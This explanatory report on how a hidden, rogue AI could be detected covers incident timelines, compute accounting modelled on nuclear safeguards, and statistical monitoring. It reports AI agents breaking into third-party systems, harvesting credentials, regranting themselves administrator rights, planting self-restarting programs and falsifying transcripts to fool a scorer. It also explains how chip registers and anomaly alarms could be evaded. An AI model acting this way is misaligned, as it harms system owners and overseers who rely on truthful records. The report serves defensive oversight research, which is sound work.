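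After the agents were contained at Hugging Face, they stayed active on OpenAI's research network for another six days. The alarm on July 19 came at 12:03 p.m., and responders began stopping the tests at 5:37 p.m. In those five and a half hours, agents took over the machine they were running on and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm. The same day, agents running a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators again. OpenAI shut down the last known copy from the model family on July 29.

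OpenAI's response time on July 19 was between five and a half hours and ten days, depending on what counts as effective action. Five and a half hours is quick for human investigators, but it was nearly half the time the agents had needed to spread through Hugging Face.

### Breaches that came to light months later

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents during cyber tests. The company found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, records of what its models had done and written. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests went back to April.

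The scan missed a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It then broke into third-party systems. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that it kept harvesting credentials until it had used up its allotted computation. Anthropic found the transcripts only in August, while collecting material for METR.

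Anthropic's assessment of the four incidents explains that it had used an AI agent to search for transcripts of tests that might have had internet access. That search missed a whole set of transcripts, so the January case never reached a reviewer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search of that size.

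| Incident | Began | First noticed | Traced to its source | Stopped | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents misuse the package store | April 20 | About May 26 (36 days) | About May 26 (36 days) | July 20 (91 days), after a brief interruption from July 5 | August 5 (107 days) |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | By July 13 (2 days) | July 20 (9 days) | July 13 at Hugging Face (2 days), July 29 at OpenAI (18 days) | July 16 (5 days), with the source on July 21 (10 days) |
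| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks third parties | January | August (6 to 8 months) | August (6 to 8 months) | Run ended when its budget ran out | September (7 to 8 months) |
| Three other Claude incidents | April at the earliest | By July 30 (up to 4 months) | By July 30 (up to 4 months) | Runs ended after 10 to 34 hours of work | July 30 (up to 4 months) |

Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before anyone noticed the activity. Once somebody read the transcripts, it was clear whose model it was. Hugging Face noticed within days but could not trace the agents without OpenAI's help. Because the victim sees the damage but the developer holds the records, a case can stay unsolved until they share information. If a rogue AI ran on rented or stolen machines, no developer would hold its records, and attribution could take much longer.

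Outsiders also found activity that OpenAI had not made public. Six independent investigators told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had left messages for each other on ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. OpenAI replied that it was still reviewing the activity, starting with the most serious cases. It disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behavior in September, according to The Indian Express.

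Other organizations have reported incidents without giving enough dates to fill a table row. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta has acknowledged that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

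### What the agents were after

None of these incidents is known to have involved preparation for a takeover. The agents were trying to pass tests. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

METR's findings on concealment are less comforting, because some OpenAI agents falsified their transcripts. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They wrongly believed it would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained such falsified entries, all of them small. In every case METR saw, the agents' written reasoning concerned the scorer and not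 human overseers, but the method would deceive a human reader just as well.

It took longer to establish why the agents had broken in than whose they were. Hugging Face and OpenAI both believed the agents were there to steal test solutions. Five weeks after OpenAI's first account, METR concluded that they had mainly been trying to learn how the scorer worked. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, used about $400,000 worth of computation, and had some 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

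A model's written reasoning can be misleading. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real targets because the models thought the targets were simulated, as they had repeatedly written. It later withdrew that explanation. When its researchers replayed the Claude Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The evidence that these agents had no larger plan is still fairly good, because their actions also fit the tests they were taking. It would be weaker if it rested only on what they wrote.

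The agents also created accounts and programs that an AI preparing a takeover would want. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, and at Hugging Face the agents set up self-restarting programs on eleven machines. Someone who found only the accounts and programs could not have told whether they were meant for a test or for a longer plan.

The Indian Express reports that computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had doubted that capable models would necessarily escape human control, now think companies have neglected basic controls more than they had expected. But they do not consider the incidents evidence that humans are losing control, because people could still intervene and the agents showed little sign of persistent goals of their own.

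It is hard to know whether a covert AI would stay hidden for longer than these agents did. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week and crashed the server they depended on. An AI trying to stay hidden would avoid both. But the agents also worked in test environments without the safeguards of released products, and OpenAI believes that the monitoring it uses in those products would have caught the Hugging Face attack. The first difference seems more important for an AI with long-term plans, because it could choose where to work and how much to do at a time.

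### Human intruders

Security companies have measured detection delays for human intruders for much longer. They call the delay dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before the owner finds out. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes a yearly median for the intrusions it investigates. The median was 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024.

The fall is partly due to better detection and partly due to ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and reveal themselves by demanding money. In Mandiant's figures for 2024, the median was 5 days when the attacker informed the victim, 10 days when the victim discovered the intrusion itself, and 26 days when another outsider, such as the police, told the victim. A covert attacker never sends a ransom note, so the overall median is a poor guide to how long one would go unnoticed.

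Hugging Face's two days compare well with any of these figures, but AI intruders can do more than human ones in the same amount of time. The agents performed most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions in four days, a pace no human team could have kept up.

The closest human parallel to covert preparation is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In February 2024, US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency reported that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water organizations. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the US. China denies involvement.

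Volt Typhoon stayed hidden largely by using stolen passwords and the administrative tools already installed on its victims' machines, so its activity looked like ordinary maintenance. It also took little that anyone would miss. Five years is twice the 30 months the attacker in the growth model needed to catch up, though Volt Typhoon mostly kept the access it had instead of growing.

### Intrusions that nobody finds

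Every figure so far comes from an intrusion that somebody discovered. Undiscovered intrusions have no dwell time to report, so the statistics exclude them, even though they are likely to be the longest.

Suppose investigators know of six intrusions, which lasted 5, 8, 10, 12, 20 and 40 days before discovery. They publish the median, 11 days, which leaves out any intrusion not yet discovered. If four more intruders have been inside undetected for three years, the median for all ten intrusions is 30 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, 20 and 40. If there are seven hidden intruders instead of four, the seventh of the 13 values is the median, and it belongs to a hidden intruder, so the true median is more than three years.

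A fall in the published median dwell time can mean either that defenders have become faster or that patient intruders have become harder to find. Ransomware makes the median even harder to interpret, because each additional attack revealed by a ransom note adds another short dwell time to the sample.

The record of AI incidents is also biased toward short delays because it covers so little time. An incident that began in January 2026 and takes two years to discover will not appear in any table until 2028. Suppose two incidents begin each month from January on, and people discover one after a month and the other after 24 months. By the end of September, they will have found only incidents of the first kind, so the average delay in their records will be one month, although the true average is 12.5. Anthropic took six to eight months to find its January case, which is close to the longest delay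 that a list of 2026 incidents could contain by now.

Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many cases remain undiscovered. Ecologists do this with fish by marking those in a first catch and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Anthropic found three incidents in its first scan and four in a larger search, including the original three. The first scan had caught three-quarters of the incidents found in the second, so the estimated total is 3 divided by 3/4, or four, which would leave none undiscovered.

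That estimate is valid only if the searches were independent and every incident was equally easy to find. The searches weren't independent, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the larger one. Incidents also weren't equally easy to find. Both searches covered Anthropic's own transcripts, so neither could have found a copy of a model running on somebody else's servers, which would leave no transcript at Anthropic.

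## What compute accounting would need to achieve

A hidden copy of a model still runs on chips, and every chip has a manufacturer, a buyer and a location. Compute accounting means keeping a verified record of where AI chips are and what people use them for. With a good enough record, a defender could notice a hidden AI's growth without already suspecting that the AI existed, because some chips would be missing or in use for no known reason.

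Nuclear inspectors have kept similar records for uranium and plutonium since the 1960s. Their rules specify numerically how accurate a record must be. Their failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program before 1991 shows that accurate records of declared material can miss undeclared activity.

### The material balance

The inspectors belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA. They start from what a site held at the last count, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with a new count. The agency calls the difference material unaccounted for:

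MUF = PB + X − Y − PE,

where PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the additions, Y the removals and PE the physical inventory at the end. A data center that started a quarter with 10,000 chips, received 2,000, scrapped 500 and then counted 11,400 would have 100 chips unaccounted for.

For items that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. Powders and liquids never balance exactly because every measurement has an error. The IAEA expects a standard error of about 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 1% at a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% at a waste store.

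A small percentage error in measuring a large flow can hide a large theft. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the standard error of its yearly balance is 1%, or 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a false alarm in 5% of balances, they have to set the alarm at 1.64 standard errors. To trigger it 90% of the time, a theft has to exceed that threshold by another 1.28 standard errors, for a total of about 230 kilograms. A yearly balance alone is less likely to detect a smaller theft, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and interim checks.

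Chips have serial numbers and don't evaporate, so a chip inventory could in principle match the actual stock exactly. But it would be hard to register every chip and keep track of it afterward.

### The nuclear standard, and how Iraq got around it

The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing.

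How soon inspectors must notice a loss of nuclear material depends on how long a thief would need to turn it into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Its traditional goals are to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or unused highly enriched uranium, three months for spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days a well-prepared thief would need with plutonium metal.

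The detection probability is the chance that the checks reveal a diversion that has happened. The agency's traditional inspection criteria set a target of 90% where a high probability is required and 20% where a low one is enough. The agency now sets many of its targets country by country.

Iraq had accepted these inspections. Before 1991, inspectors visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in place. They could visit only agreed points in declared buildings. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, and at undeclared sites such as Tarmiya, engineers were working on electromagnetic separators to enrich uranium for a bomb. This work was never in the accounts the inspectors checked, so the accounts still balanced. Inspectors uncovered the program only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider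 access and a defector had described the separators.

Iraq also planned to exploit the gap between inspections. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash program to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a bomb before inspectors could respond. Inspectors checked the fuel that November and found it all there. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991, and inspectors learned of the plan only in 1995, from another defector.

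In 1993 the IAEA started a program to verify that a country's declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement. Countries that sign it must report on related activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places outside the declared facilities, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples that may contain traces of undeclared work. The agency still says it cannot provide absolute assurance.

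### How many chips matter, how soon and how surely

The IAEA can base a threshold on physics, because less than a certain amount of plutonium will not explode. Chips have no comparable threshold, because two of them can run one copy of a useful model and each additional pair can run another.

How much unaccounted compute matters therefore depends on what the hidden AI would use it for. Running a copy of itself would take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a frontier model. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At the rate assumed earlier for a high-end chip, that is about 347 million chip-hours, or 145,000 chips running for 100 days.

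The table shows how many chips inspectors would have to check to catch each use. It assumes that they choose chips at random from a stock of 10 million, and that each check reliably shows whether a chip is in its recorded place and doing its recorded work. If the intruder uses d chips and the inspectors check a share f of the stock, the probability that they miss all the intruder's chips is about (1 − f)^d. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, f has to be 1 − 0.1^(1/d).

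| What the hidden AI does | Chips needed | Random checks for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one copy of a 122-billion-parameter model | 2 | 6.8 million |
| Runs one copy of a trillion-parameter model | about 13 | 1.6 million |
| Trains a model like Kimi K2.5 in five and a half months | 1,000 | 23,000 |
| Runs a thousand copies of the 122-billion-parameter model | 2,000 | 11,500 |
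| Trains a model like Grok 4 in 100 days | 145,000 | 160 |

If inspectors could check any chip in the world, they would need few checks to find a secret frontier training run, but they would have to check most of the world's chips to find a single running copy of a model.

These figures make no allowance for innocent mistakes. If 1% of the records on 10 million chips are wrong because of breakdowns, resales and typing errors, 100,000 chips are unaccounted for. An intruder that held all of them could train a model like Grok 4 in under five months, or run 50,000 copies of the smaller model in the table. Inspectors who checked 160 chips at random would find one or two wrong records even if there was no intruder, so a single missing chip would be weak evidence of one. For the loss of 1,000 chips to stand out, the records would need an error rate well below one chip in 10,000, or somebody would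 have to explain each discrepancy individually.

A hidden AI needs much less time to prepare than a bomb maker. Copying a model took at most an hour in the Palisade experiment, so no inventory could be frequent enough to catch a copy before it was working. Training a model takes months, and a quarterly inventory would be a reasonable minimum for catching a five-month run while there was still time to stop it. An attacker that doubled in size every two months, as in the growth model, would grow 64-fold between yearly inventories, 2.8-fold between quarterly ones and 1.4-fold between monthly ones.

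Regular inventories could be enough even if each one would probably miss the attacker, provided that their results are independent. To cut the attacker's chance of success to 5%, the defender in the growth model needed a discovery rate of about 11% a month. A quarterly inventory with a 28% chance of finding the attacker each time would provide that rate, because the chance of nine failures in a row would then be about 5%. If the attacker's chips were never in the record, however, all nine inventories would fail for the same reason, as repeated visits to Tuwaitha did.

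### How far practice is from this

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. The best public accounts come from Epoch AI, which works mainly from company earnings, media reports and analysts' estimates. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, comparing each chip with the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and its figures still include chips that owners have retired. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category in its ownership figures, which had inflated the total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Epoch AI studies the industry and was not trying to detect hidden chips, but that much computing power would be enough for nearly seven Grok 4 training runs.

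The search for smuggled chips is the closest thing to a real test of chip accounting. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around the restrictions with front companies and false labels, such as marking some shipments as tea or toys. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The profits from three reported cases totaled more than twice the responsible US agency's annual budget for export enforcement.

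Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's AI computing power. Indictments and news reports described nearly 300,000, though many of these allegations are still unproven. To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. Its median guess was 25%, partly because about that share of tax evasion is detected, but it considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. The detection probability, which the IAEA sets in advance as a target, is therefore the least certain number in the estimate for chips.

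One of the cases is a small material balance. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, or about 37% of the imports, although under Epoch AI's model it is possible that none of them went to China.

The IAEA also compares one site's reported shipments with the next site's reported receipts. Customs records allow the same comparison for chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Clerical errors are unlikely to explain a gap that large, but Epoch AI did not publish the comparison until September 2026, well after most of the servers had arrived.

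Smuggled chips are missing only from the American record. The companies that bought them know where they are and would notice if a stranger were using them, so a rogue AI could not simply collect them. But a defender in Washington cannot inspect them or ask their owners for logs. The estimates show that people with ordinary commercial motives can move more chips than a frontier training run needs, and that the authorities cannot determine how many were moved, even afterward.

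### The chip-location rules of late 2026

American lawmakers have drafted the Chip Security Act, a law to track exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft would accept facility inspections, statements from companies, or location signals from the chips themselves. The strictest option is location signals, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and the chip's owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers away.

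In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said in November that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to put the bill into the annual defense package. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for decades. In the version that a House committee passed in March, the requirement would take effect within a year of enactment, and periodic on-site audits are one acceptable method. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who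 knows the date of an audit can bring the chips back for it, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at random and on short notice. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the IAEA lists borrowing material from another site during an inspection as a known concealment method.

On November 30, before Congress acted, Nvidia announced that specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can confirm a chip's identity and location for American government audits. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, it covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse. The newsletter *Weekly* quotes an Epoch AI figure of about 20 million AI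 chips in the world's data centers in 2026, which would put the software's coverage at roughly half a percent.

These location rules exist to keep chips out of China, so they apply to chips abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If a rogue AI ran in an American data center, they would not cover its chips, and even abroad it could use a chip without moving it.

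### Registered chips, hidden work

An intruder can use a chip in its owner's rack and then return it to normal work with nothing missing, whereas stolen plutonium has to leave the building before it can become a bomb. Similarly, the operator of an inspected nuclear reactor can secretly put in extra uranium, let the reactor turn some of it into plutonium, and take it out again. All the declared fuel is still there, so inspectors also examine how the reactor has been running.

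Records of chip use are much sparser than records of chip ownership. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 are available to rent. Even the most closely watched users' compute is hard to measure from outside. Google DeepMind may have had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

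Working backward from use to chips gives an even wider range. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China would need about 558,000 H100-equivalents to do the AI work it apparently does if the chips are kept fairly busy, and 2.8 million if the whole stock runs at 20% of capacity. The two figures differ because they assume different amounts of idle time, which would be useful to a hidden AI.

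Records of rented chips are reliable only if they identify the real customer. An AI that paid its bills through a front company would appear in the accounts as an ordinary customer, and no computing power would be unaccounted for. ChinaTalk argues that the US government needs something like the know-your-customer rules that banks follow, because otherwise it cannot tell how China uses American computing power. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 partly addresses this. Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, explains that an overseas data center can now need a license if it starts supplying significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even from chips it already has. Because the rule depends on where a customer is headquartered, it would not affect a rogue AI that posed as a small American business.

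Researchers have proposed ways to check the work that chips do. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters they hold. Developers would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random, compare the fingerprints with the record, and repeat parts of the training to confirm that it was genuine. He also proposed registering chips from the factory onward, since fingerprints are useless if a developer can train on chips the inspectors don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six largely separate methods, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Many of these technologies still have to be built or tested against someone determined to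 cheat.

Both proposals are meant for governments that distrust each other. Inspectors looking for a rogue AI would get access more easily, because most owners would want to know if an intruder was using their chips. But the records would be harder to trust. A cheating government has to falsify its books from outside the inspectors' equipment, while an AI might be running on the same machines that keep the books. If it controlled the inventory as OpenAI's agents controlled their package store, it could list working chips as scrapped. This corresponds to another trick the IAEA warns about, overstating what has left the site. The fingerprints and counts would have to come from hardware that software on the chip cannot alter, or from a person checking the racks against a list.

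Compute accounting would also have to keep up with a falling requirement. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2040 as today, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, the 145,000 chips needed to train a model like Grok 4 would fall to 58,000 after one year and about 9,300 after three. The cost of running a model of fixed ability has fallen even faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the task, according to Epoch AI. Any fixed threshold in law would therefore soon be too high to cover new models of the ability it was meant to cover.

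How much this matters depends on what the defender fears. If an ability is dangerous in itself, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold has to fall every year until accounting can no longer enforce it. If the danger is an AI that outgrows its opponents, better algorithms also improve the defender's models, and the intruder still needs a large share of the world's chips. Accounting would remain useful for much longer against the second danger.

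### What large-scale growth cannot hide

Chips leave traces outside anyone's inventory. The largest AI data center known to Epoch AI has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. At the same 1.6 kilowatts and $50,000 per H100-equivalent, the 145,000 chips for a model like Grok 4 would need about 230 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized city, and $7 billion of equipment. Renting them at the prices in the Palisade experiment would cost $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion. Power companies, builders, tax offices and neighbors would know that something large was there, so the register would only need to show them who was supposed to own it.

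Outsiders can measure sites whose owners do not publish figures. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. The main weakness is that outsiders can miss sites. The Chinese figures in Federal Reserve (2026) data on AI computing clusters should be treated as lower bounds, according to a note to the data, because so much in China is opaque.

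This argument is strong for sites of that size but weak for small ones. A thousand chips draw about 1.6 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district, and 13 chips draw about as much as a few electric ovens. An AI could also split its work among many small sites, though training would be slower because the chips would have to exchange data over ordinary networks.

The manufacturing side favors the defender more. A handful of companies design and make nearly all advanced AI chips, and by Epoch AI's count five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A register that began at the factory would leave out chips made earlier, so inspectors would not know how many already existed, as the Allied inspectors in Germany did not know how much existed before they arrived. But those older chips would soon matter less, because the computing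 power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, most of the world's AI computing power would be in chips registered at the factory within a few years.

Compute accounting could therefore expose covert growth only in hardware: front companies buying chips by the thousand, stolen servers, an unexplained data center, or a large training run on machines that are supposed to be idle. It would not reveal a few copies on rented chips, nor would it detect stolen passwords or knowledge. It would also miss a rogue AI that did its training inside an AI company, because the company's records would be in order.

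Even so, accounting could help the defender without finding the AI. In the growth model, an attacker that stopped growing at a tenth of the defender's strength never caught up. If the world had 10 million chips and a register made it too risky for a hidden AI to use more than about a thousand, the AI would be limited to 0.01% of the total. It would have to win through access, surprise or other people's machines, and its share of the world's computing power would shrink each year it waited.

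## What monitoring and anomaly detection would need to achieve

Somebody has to watch behavior to find out who is using a stolen password, or whether an agent inside a company still follows its instructions, because a register of chips cannot show either. Anomaly detection means raising an alarm when observed behavior departs from a known normal pattern, called the baseline.

### How quickly the defender has to notice

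Monitoring must detect a threat early enough for the defender to attribute it and respond effectively before the attacker could win. The time from detection to the moment the attacker could win is the warning time.

In the main example of the growth model, the attacker caught up after about 30 months and the defender needed three months to respond. If attribution took another month, the defender would have to detect the attacker by about month 26. The average delay before detection would have to be much shorter than that, because many attackers would stay hidden for longer than the average. If the discovery rate is constant, limiting the attacker's chance of staying hidden past month 26 to 5% requires an average delay of about a third of the available time, or a little under nine months.

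Defenders have far less time once an attack has begun. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were active there for about two days, and it took another week to establish whose they were. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) argues that an emergency response to an AI system acting covertly may need information within hours or even minutes. Public databases of AI incidents can take days to months to add a report, and the European Union's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. Reports that arrive this slowly could still help against an attacker that needs two years to prepare, but in a fast attack they would mostly help later victims.

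### One rogue among a million agents

Suppose a company runs a million AI agents, one of which is rogue. Its monitor flags a rogue agent 99% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary agents. The monitor will probably flag the rogue agent, along with about 1,000 ordinary ones, so an analyst who opens one of these alarms at random has about a 0.1% chance of looking at the rogue.

If the monitor ran once a day and each alarm took two hours to investigate, the company would need 250 full-time analysts, who would spend nearly all their time on false alarms. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would hardly help them, but cutting the false-alarm rate to one in a million would leave about one false alarm for each true one.

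A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged agents, would achieve the same while raising the chance of missing the rogue only from 1% to 2%. This works if the tests make independent mistakes. If the same legitimate but unusual jobs set off both tests, most of the thousand false alarms will remain.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues faced a real problem of this kind when they looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what an AI system's developers or deployers intend. They used transcripts of AI conversations that users had posted on X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. A keyword search returned 3,391,950 posts with a screenshot or a link to a chat. A cheap language model, told to keep anything doubtful, discarded about 95% of these, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9, with instructions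 to choose the lower score when unsure.

Only about one in 205 of the posts that passed the first filter was credible. These 895 posts scored 5 or more, the level at which scheming or something close to it was a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. After merging posts about the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents.

To check the scoring, two human experts rated 52 posts. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70 (1 is perfect agreement), and Claude's agreement with their consensus was 0.77. This is good evidence that a model can sort posts like these about as well as a person, but the check did not measure how many real incidents the first filter discarded.

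Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. In one incident, an AI model pretended for seven hours to be a different model. In the highest-scoring incident, which scored 8, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code for matplotlib, a widely used software library. Of the 698 incidents, 668 scored 5 or 6. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing catastrophic, and they note that poor understanding of instructions could explain several of the most harmful cases.

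This method can show that AI systems sometimes act covertly in ordinary use, which affects how worried people should be about a hidden one. The researchers cannot use it to establish how often this happens, because they do not know how many exchanges users never posted. It is also of limited use as an alarm, because a user has to see the behavior, recognize it and post it. It would therefore miss a rogue AI running on a stolen server, which has no users, and an AI that successfully deceives its user.

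### The fastest possible alarm

Evidence that is too weak to act on today can add up over weeks. In 1954 the statistician E.S. Page proposed a test that keeps a running total of such evidence. Suppose a server makes an unusual connection on 10% of ordinary days, but on 26% of days once an intruder is using it. Each day's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely that day's observation is with an intruder than without one. A day with an unusual connection scores ln(0.26/0.10), or about 0.96, and a day without one scores ln(0.74/0.90), or about −0.20. The defender adds up the scores, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and investigates when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

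While the server is clean, the scores average less than zero, so the total keeps returning to zero. Once the intruder arrives, the total rises by about 0.1 a day on average. This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much information each observation provides about the change. If the intruder raised the share of unusual days only to 14.5%, the average would be about 0.01 a day.

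A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but a longer delay. Gary Lorden worked out the best possible trade-off in 1971. If γ is the average time between false alarms and D the information per day, the shortest achievable average delay, in the worst case, is roughly

delay ≈ ln(γ) / D.

With one false alarm per 1,000 days, ln(γ) is 6.9, so the delay is about 69 days at 0.1 units a day and about 690 days at 0.01.

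Lorden's rule is accurate when false alarms are very far apart, and it overstates the delay when the evidence is weak. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact formulas for a related case, in which the defender continuously watches a quantity that fluctuates at random. If h is the threshold, then

γ = (e^h − h − 1) / D and delay = (e^(−h) + h − 1) / D.

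The defender solves the first equation for h and puts the result into the second. For the two examples, this gives about 37 and 168 days.

| Information per day | Lorden's rule, a false alarm every 1,000 days | Exact formula, a false alarm every 1,000 days | Exact formula, a false alarm every million days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 days | 37 days | 105 days |
| 0.01 | 690 days | 168 days | 821 days |
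| 0.001 | 6,900 days | 464 days | 5,917 days |

The last column matters to anyone who monitors many machines. A company with a million machines, each giving a false alarm every 1,000 days, gets 1,000 false alarms a day. To get only one a day, it has to raise the alarm threshold until each machine averages one false alarm every million days. This increases the detection delay from 37 to 105 days for an intruder that gives off a lot of information, and from 15 months to 16 years for the faintest intruder in the table.

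In the bottom row, the delay of 464 days is nearly half the time between false alarms. If the intruder were fainter still, the delay would approach 1,000 days, and the alarm would come no sooner than by chance. Lorden's rule misses this because it assumes that the intruder's behavior does not depend on how the defender sets the alarm. Ramtin and colleagues drop this assumption and call an adversary covert if the delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to its logarithm. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) extends the result to separate readings, such as daily totals.

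But an intruder this faint also does very little each day. Ramtin and colleagues multiply the intruder's daily activity by the detection delay to get its total activity before the alarm. They find that the largest possible total grows only as the square root of γ, the interval between false alarms. With a false alarm every 1,000 days, the exact formulas give a maximum of about 24 times the size of a typical daily fluctuation, whatever level of activity the intruder chooses. Raising the interval to a million days raises that maximum about 32-fold, so a company that wants fewer false alarms also lets each hidden intruder do more before the alarm.

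This maximum does not depend on how long the peace lasts, so an attacker under this kind of watch cannot increase its expected total by being more patient. In the growth model, a patient attacker gained from every extra month it went undetected. However, the limit is an average for one intruder and one monitored quantity, and it assumes that the alarm leads an investigator to the intruder. If only one alarm in a thousand is real, the investigator may well dismiss the real one.

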